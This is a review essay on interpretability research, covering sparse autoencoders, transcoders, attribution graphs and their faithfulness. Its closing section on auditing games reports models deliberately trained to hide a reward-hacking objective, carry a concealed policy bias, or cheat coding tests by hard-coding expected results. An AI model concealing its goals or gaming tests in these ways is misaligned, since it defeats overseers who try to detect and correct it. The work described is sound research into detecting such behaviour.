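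Agreement between runs would not prove that a latent is real either. Every run has the same sparsity penalty, so all of them could produce the "French law" latent from the earlier example even if the model represents "French" and "law" separately. A latent that appears in only one run may still have a well-supported effect on the model's output.

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents are canonical units, meaning basic pieces that any good dictionary would find and that do not break down further. Bussmann and colleagues report that when Leask's team doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the larger one's latents represented new concepts. The others covered concepts similar to the smaller one's, but more sparsely. Leask's team also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and found that the first SAE's latents were often made up of more basic ones.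 Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work of this kind, in which a latent for "Einstein" broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This is good evidence that latents are not the smallest units. But the second SAE is also a sparse dictionary, so its latents need not be the model's own units either.

The settings also affect whether a latent stays active when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. The most common latents nearly always stayed active. For rare ones, the average probability of staying active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, although the reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. With a larger k, more latents are nearly tied at the cutoff, so a slight change of wording can push one out. Adding a training term that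 discouraged these swaps raised the probability for rare latents by about 9 percentage points, so at least part of the instability comes from how the dictionary was trained. Some rare latents may respond to the wording itself, and those should switch off when it changes.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Researchers often score latents by how well a short description predicts where they are active. A null test measures how high these scores get when there is no learned structure to find.

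In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

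A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each SAE, then used it to judge whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random copies scored noticeably lower.

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on which token it receives. A latent that is active on a single word is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there track more abstract properties. In the random copies, most latents stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

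The SAEs found different things in the two kinds of network, but the description score did not reflect the difference. The test therefore gives little reason to doubt a latent that activates on the same idea across many different words and changes the output as predicted.

### Planted features and frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per activation.

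When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

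The success of TopK in the simpler version shows that sparse dictionaries can find true features under favourable conditions. It is unclear how the percentages carry over to language models. The planted features occurred independently, which Korznikov and colleagues think made the task easier than it would be in a real model. But the crowded space made it harder, because features overlapped more and were easier to confuse. The cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The experiment does confirm that high explained variance does not guarantee that the latents are real.

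Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with either the decoder directions or the encoder weights frozen at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
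|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing here measures how accurately the single best latent detects a concept such as a profession or a language. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. On a test of how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, the best frozen version scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

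These results are striking but weaker than they look in the headline comparison (0.69 with 0.72 and 0.73 with 0.72), which takes the best frozen version separately for each test. The frozen decoder does well on probing and badly on editing, while the soft-frozen one does the reverse. Across two model families and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

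The frozen dictionaries are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active, which is what descriptions and probes measure. In the soft-frozen decoder, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of matching a given feature closely, but a partial match may be enough to score well.

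The tests make high scores easier to get. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The editing test also trains a mask to select which latents to swap, so it can combine many imperfect ones. A researcher who picks the best of thousands of latents for a concept should therefore expect a fairly good score even from a poor dictionary. The frozen versions provide a baseline for judging that score. They are less informative about a latent that was chosen in advance and passes a causal test on new sentences, with suitable controls.

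### How reliable are the benchmarks?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined the general quality tests in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for comparing SAEs. It repeated tests on the same SAE with different seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data with known features.

Two tests failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse. In some common settings, the score fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents linked to a bias in a probe's training data and measures how much of the bias disappears. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained ones.

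Sparse probing did better because its scores generally rose as the latents matched the true features more closely, but the scores reached a ceiling too early. In one setting, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between its latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the usual five. But only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish between four similar Matryoshka SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

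The audit supports the view that the frozen dictionaries expose a weakness in the tests. With the usual five datasets and one latent, Chanin estimates that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The trained dictionary and the best frozen one differed by only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three seeds, but a test this imprecise could still easily miss a real difference between dictionaries.

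Chanin's audit also weakens part of the case for newer designs. Bussmann and colleagues relied on both of the tests that failed the audit when they argued that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better. Their finding on absorption comes from a different test, which Chanin did not audit because it detects one specific defect. That finding is easier to trust because researchers know how absorption arises and can check for it one latent at a time.

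## Replacement models and the mechanisms they may get wrong

Researchers can know what many individual latents respond to without knowing how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. To learn that, they need to trace how latents affect one another, usually by building a replacement model from transcoders. This introduces a new kind of artifact, because the replacement could compute the same outputs in a different way from the original, even if every latent is easy to interpret and the reconstruction error is small. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model computes its outputs the way the original does.

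### Cross-layer transcoders

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the input of one MLP, as in an ordinary, per-layer transcoder, but can contribute to the predicted output at that layer and at every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

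ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here a(1) lists how strongly each latent at layer 1 is active, and the matrix D(1→ℓ) holds the directions along which those latents write to layer ℓ. The training objective resembles an SAE's, with errors and penalties summed over layers.

The advantage of this design is shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into latents at layer 1. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the shorter explanation is unfaithful.

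The researchers' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Errors build up because each layer receives input that the replaced layers before it have already distorted. The test prompts were also harder to predict than ordinary text, since the researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, so the two rates are not comparable.

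### From a replacement model to a graph

A replacement that disagrees with the original on half of the test prompts is a poor guide to what the original did on any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called a local replacement model, in four steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. Each of these constants is an error node.
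3. They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values from the original run. They also freeze the scaling factors that the model uses to normalize its activations.
4. They calculate how much each latent, input token and error node contributes to every later latent and to the output.

The last step is simple because of the third. With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which each latent becomes active. Everything between one latent and the next consists of addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The direct influence of latent s on a later latent t is

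A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The influences on t add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose that a "Texas" latent receives 4 from "Dallas" latents, 1 from a "state" latent and 3 from error nodes. Its input is 8, and three-eighths of it has no explanation, because error nodes have no inputs of their own to trace.

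The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. They then group latents with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

A local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. If an MLP's output is 10, the error node adds 8 when the transcoder predicts 2 and 15 when it predicts −5, so the total is 10 in both cases.

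A match without error nodes is better evidence, but it also has limits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that one kind of circuit was absent from its smallest model, and treats its 98.7% match as ruling out a poor decomposition as the reason. That doesn't follow, because a replacement model can produce the right token without using that circuit. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. That paper says researchers judge cross-layer transcoders by whether their outputs match, but Ameisen and colleagues also apply a stricter test, in which they change something inside both the original model and its replacement and compare the effects.

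### How closely the mechanisms match

In one test, researchers ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much later latents changed in the original model. The influence predicted by the graphs and the measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order. The graphs were therefore fairly good at predicting which effects would be large. The researchers ignored the sign of each effect, so the test didn't measure whether the graphs correctly predicted increases and decreases.

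In another test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error comes from the direction of the shift, not its size.

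The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes could become badly wrong, perhaps because the normalization was frozen. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were worse on size and slightly worse on direction. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for one or two steps than for a long chain.

### What interventions can confirm

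Ameisen and colleagues use a graph to form hypotheses, not as proof of a mechanism, and then test those hypotheses by intervening in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" latents to "Texas" latents, which led, together with "capital" latents, to the answer "Austin". It also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

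When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" latents weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap alone would show only that the model can use these latents to get from a state to its capital, but the two results together are good evidence that it did so on this prompt.

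These tests have several weaknesses, most of which Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers usually change a whole supernode, or group of latents, at once because individual latents are often too specific. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. They chose the groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Still, a successful test supports only a claim about the group and leaves the finer connections in the graph untested.

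The researchers also choose which layers to change, typically by trying several ranges and using the one with the largest effect. This makes an impressive result easier to get, so a fair control would try as many ranges on unrelated latents. Setting a latent to zero is often not enough to change the output, so the researchers push it to a negative multiple of its original strength, which may take the model outside its normal range.

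The method itself guarantees some effects. In constrained patching, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold them fixed and run the rest of the model. Suppose the graph shows latent A acting directly on latent B, and B reads from a layer within that range. With attention frozen, B has to change as predicted, because the edge and the experiment use the same directions in the same calculation. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free". The real test is whether the change in B then affects a third latent and the output. The 0.72 correlation comes from patches covering three layers, so the method may guarantee some of that agreement.

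Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the effect on the model's output, which the method does not guarantee. Even then, the results may support a rough account but not its details. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the latents for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the latents for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The experiment supports the separate path for the last digit, but not a precise account of how that path works.

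### Missing attention and too many error nodes

Freezing attention makes the graph linear, but it also removes the explanation of why a model attends to one token and not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step where the model identified 1945 as the right year.

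In other cases the transcoder cannot reconstruct enough of the activation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitalization, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. They think the transcoder failed because such text is very different from what it normally processes.

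Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this figure is hard to quantify, and that their published cases are a biased sample because they are successes. The figure is for how often they found an explanation, and nobody has measured how many of those explanations are correct. The failures with attention and error nodes at least leave a visible gap in the graph, whereas a neat graph of the wrong mechanism would be harder to notice.

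Anthropic researchers soon filled part of the gap in attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents. A layer contains several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. Before normalization, a head's score for how much token q should attend to token k is

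score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ · W · x(k)

where x(q) and x(k) are the activations at the two tokens and W is a matrix specific to the head. If each activation is a sum of latents plus an error, multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some of the largest terms involved latents for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed these latents from the score calculation on the "Sally" token, in the 3–10% of heads that were most involved. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to "correct answer" latents. They tested this by suppressing those latents on option B and adding them to the wrong options.

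The method has drawbacks. The researchers switched from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried accumulated too much error. As a result, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied. When a head attends more to one token, it attends less to others, and the method does not automatically show why those others received less attention. Part of the attention score can also remain unexplained, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers a related method that measures how much.

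### Right answers by the wrong route

Researchers can demonstrate unfaithfulness when they already know the true mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note on preliminary work, used a small network that outputs the absolute value of each entry in its input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the right solution, with separate latents for the positive and negative values of each entry. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this specific input and produced the entire output for it, although the network processes it like any other input.

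Such a latent might have the strength max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write equally to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, its strength is 1 and the output is exactly right. If the first entry drops to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but this latent gives 0.9 for all three. The sparsity penalty favours this latent because it replaces three active latents with one, the same kind of reduction that causes absorption.

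The error shows up in the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a training term that penalizes differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, which removed the memorizing latent in the toy case. How well this would work in a language model is uncertain. Olah expects superposition to blur a real model's Jacobian, and if so, a perfect match would not be desirable.

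Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because an early latent can write directly to a late layer. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network by hand that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reconstructed both layers perfectly with no active latents in the second. Eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. But the original network cannot compute the answer without its one second-layer neuron.

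The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because the penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated output vectors. If an active latent of strength 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the concatenated vector has length √2, or about 1.41. If two separate latents each wrote one of those vectors, their lengths would sum to 2. The shortcut could also improve a graph's replacement score, a common measure of the share of influence that reaches the output without passing through an error node. A shorter path has fewer places where errors can enter.

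Lange and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contribution built up steadily across layers.

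The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, which includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. The per-layer graph had general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with latents for "sell" and related words. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these latents changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. The researchers could not find a counterpart to the verb latents in the cross-layer graph.

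This is good evidence that the directions of the verb latents affect the model's choice of verb form in more than one text. As Lange and colleagues acknowledge, it does not settle which graph is right about the licence, because nobody knows the true circuit. But a researcher with only one of the tools would have had no reason to suspect that the other leads to a different conclusion.

In a discussion of the work, one commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different computations. Which of them is right depends on the purpose. Predicting failures requires a replacement that keeps working on new inputs, while finding out whether a model carries out the intermediate steps of a calculation requires one that uses the same method as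 the model, since a lookup table could give the same answers.

### Tests on open models

The hand-built examples show that unfaithful replacements are possible, but not how common they are. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a more realistic case, a task that researchers had already partly explained in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to predict a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

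Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder contained relevant latents, but some of the most influential ones did not depend on the starting year in the way the neurons do. One promoted large numbers in general, including 62 when the war had started in 1790. Another contributed only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire selected the latents from a single prompt and examined each one alone, so a larger set might together reproduce the neurons' behaviour, although the individual latents still divide the task differently from the neurons.

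In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that some latents are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies are a minority of each dictionary but typically make up around half or more of the active latents in late layers. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the original MLP's. The neuron copies alone matched the MLP's Jacobian just as well, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05.

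Those other latents may still be useful. Many respond cleanly to specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picks out, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents those phrases. The test covers only small changes, and if Olah is right about superposition, even an ideal transcoder would score below 1. But a score of 0.05 is hard to reconcile with the idea that most latents stand for steps in the MLP's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary results for cross-layer transcoders. In two open ones, the latents that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least.

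They also built a replacement model from the neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction. It reconstructed MLP outputs worse than the transcoders did, but matched the original model's predictions better. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. When the researchers dropped one term from the training objective, their replacement layers still reproduced activations with low error, but mixing them with the original layers changed the predictions much more. Lower reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a replacement is more faithful.

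Papers on newer designs mostly report that more of the graph avoids error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a cross-layer transcoder distribute its active latents freely across layers. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 over a per-layer design with the same number of active latents. The completeness score, which gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from latents, rose by 0.008. Neither score tests whether the latents interact as the model's own parts do. Testing that still requires intervening in the original model.

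## Discovering a hypothesis and supporting a claim

Premise 3 is that a tool with these defects cannot support conclusions about a model's internals. This assumes that the support has to come from the tool. But researchers often use a sparse dictionary only to find a hypothesis, which they then test another way, and even an unreliable tool can lead them to a true one.

### Discovery and justification

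Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they test and defend it. They often associate the terms with Hans Reichenbach's work in the 1930s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes an older disagreement behind them. Bacon and Newton thought the right method of arriving at a claim also supports it. Huygens thought researchers should test a claim by comparing its implications with what they observe. As views like Huygens's spread in the nineteenth century, so did the idea that the merit of a hypothesis does not depend on how someone came up with it.

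Premise 3 makes sense on Bacon's view, since a faulty instrument would weaken every claim based on it. On Huygens's view, the fault matters only if it also affects the test. A metal detector that sometimes reacts to wet sand can still lead someone to a buried coin, and digging will settle whether the coin is there. But the detector's silence is weak evidence that the beach has no coins.

Some philosophers add a middle stage, pursuit, in which researchers develop an idea before testing it. A poor tool can do harm at this stage even if the final test is sound, because researchers may spend their time on false leads and never think of better ideas.

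### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for SAEs. They argue that SAEs may be less effective than simpler methods at acting on a concept specified in advance, but are especially good at finding unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher cannot say beforehand which concept will answer the question, even if the concept is familiar.

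One of their examples is about what makes people engage with news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis that headlines containing the described concept get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

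The SAE's defects do little harm here because the test doesn't require the SAE. Once a concept has a name, people or a language model can label which headlines contain it and check whether it predicts engagement. The labels would still cover the relevant headlines even if the latent missed half of them. But when the SAE itself has to detect the concept, every miss is an error.

Peng and colleagues apply the same argument to research on language models, including the work on rhyme and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is weaker there. Labelled prompts can show that a model's answers vary with some concept in its input, but not that the model represents the concept at a particular layer or uses it there. Testing that requires another method of studying the activations, such as a linear probe or activation patching.

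Researchers also disagree about how much discovery is worth. In an online discussion, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called finding unknowns promising, but a weaker achievement than the crisp, complete decomposition people had first hoped for. Sam Marks of Anthropic replied that perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unanticipated problems.

### Five claims of increasing strength

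How much a tool's defects matter depends on the claim. The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest, each with a test that would usually be enough to support it.

| Claim | What reconstruction error and artifacts do to it | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| A property can be decoded from an activation | Little. A flawed latent may understate how well the property can be decoded | Accurate predictions on new labelled texts, using a latent or probe chosen beforehand |
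| A direction influences the output | The error does little, since steering leaves it in place. Artifacts can make the label wrong | The predicted change in output, with no such change for control directions |
| The direction mediates a behaviour | The latent may carry only part of the relevant feature, with the rest in other latents or in the error | Swapping the direction's natural values between matched prompts carries the behaviour with them |
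| A described circuit is the whole mechanism | The error may contain another route, and a replacement model may take a shortcut | The circuit alone preserves the behaviour, removing it abolishes the behaviour, and each step responds as predicted on new inputs |
| Nothing else relevant is present | Either defect can hide the missing thing | A search that reliably finds similar things when researchers have planted them |

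Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, give exact tests for mediation. They take pairs of matched prompts, where the model shows some behaviour more on prompt c₁ than on prompt c₀. The feature naturally has the value Z₁ on the first and Z₀ on the second. If Y(c, z) is the behaviour on prompt c when researchers set the feature to z, the natural difference between the prompts is

Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

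Che and Li then copy the feature's value in each direction:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Suppose a model declines to answer 60% of questions about obscure people and 20% of questions about famous ones. If copying the feature's value from the obscure prompts into the famous ones raises the rate for famous people from 20% to 50%, installation is 30/40, or 0.75. If copying the value from the famous prompts into the obscure ones lowers the rate for obscure people from 60% to 50%, removal is 10/40, or 0.25. The feature can produce most of the behaviour, but the model depends on it much less. This can happen when several parts of the model carry the same information, so removing one has little effect.

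A tool's defects weaken claims of completeness and absence the most. These claims cover everything the researchers did not pick out, including the reconstruction error, so researchers have no particular direction to change in a test.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports latents for the polite, hedging and apologetic language of refusals, but "no confabulation marker", a latent that would identify made-up answers. As worded, this absence claim covers only the dictionary of latents, so it doesn't show that the model lacks such a marker. A probe trained on labelled examples of correct and made-up answers would be a better test, since it could find a marker that the dictionary had missed.

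Premise 3 is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it is close to right for the last two claims in the table. For mediation, it is a good reason to demand further tests.

### Does Gemma recognise what it doesn't know?

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to study why language models make up facts. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

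For each latent, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They scored each latent on the entity type where it separated the two groups least well, then selected the latents with the highest scores. This ruled out latents that worked only for films, for example. In Gemma 2 2B, one selected latent is active on known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another is active on unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

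The SAE contributed less to the discovery than it might seem, because the researchers had already sorted the entities into known and unknown. With those labels, they could have computed a difference-in-means direction without an SAE. The SAE's contribution was to show that single latents separate the two groups across all four entity types.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities, using ten random latents as controls. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer nearly every time. Removing that direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. They concluded that the direction plays a crucial role in whether the model declines.

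Che and Li reproduced the separation and the steering effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But the added vector was about twice as long as a normal activation. When they set the latent to a high value within its natural range, at the entity's last token only, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to the value the original steering reached, at the same token, raised the share by 12 points.

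They also ran the installation and removal tests on these latents, on difference-in-means directions for known and unknown entities, and on a set of 147 latents that track singular and plural subjects in a small Pythia model. The table shows the fraction of the natural difference that each edit accounted for.

| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Singular/plural latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
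| Difference-in-means direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

None of the four results for the entity latents was statistically distinguishable from zero. The latents for singular and plural passed, which shows that latents from a sparse dictionary can pass these tests, at least as a group. The result for Gemma's difference-in-means direction suggests that the model depends on something related to familiarity at that token, and that the published latents capture little of it.

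This does not fully refute the original claim. Che and Li changed one layer and one token at a time, while Ferrando and colleagues removed their direction throughout the model. In a control experiment on a different kind of refusal, Che and Li found that removing a direction in one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Gemma may use the unknown-entity direction in many places, each with a small effect. Removing it everywhere could also have damaged other directions that overlap with it.

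There is good evidence that the latents separate known from unknown entities and that the unknown-entity direction can influence refusal, but not that this latent mediates refusal in normal use. Very strong steering is weak evidence for that last claim, and it would be just as weak if the direction came from a perfect dictionary.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

An auditing game tests discovery more directly. The organisers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to conceal its objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scores a model's answers (reward hacking). Three of the four human teams identified the objective.

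SAE-based techniques at first seemed the best for this task. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning instead of exact wording, turned out to be a good baseline. Marks took this to show that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than expected. The baseline doesn't make the teams' answers less correct, but it weakens the case for using SAEs to find them.

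Human teams cannot play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They gave it 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of training the behaviour in, and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent could chat with each model and use at most one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

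Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. Latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy until the bias became clear. The agent based its conclusion on the model's answers, so the conclusion did not depend on how well the SAE reconstructed activations. But with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

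A relevant hint did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE latents the agent was shown were for the input and output formats of programming contests, but it asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

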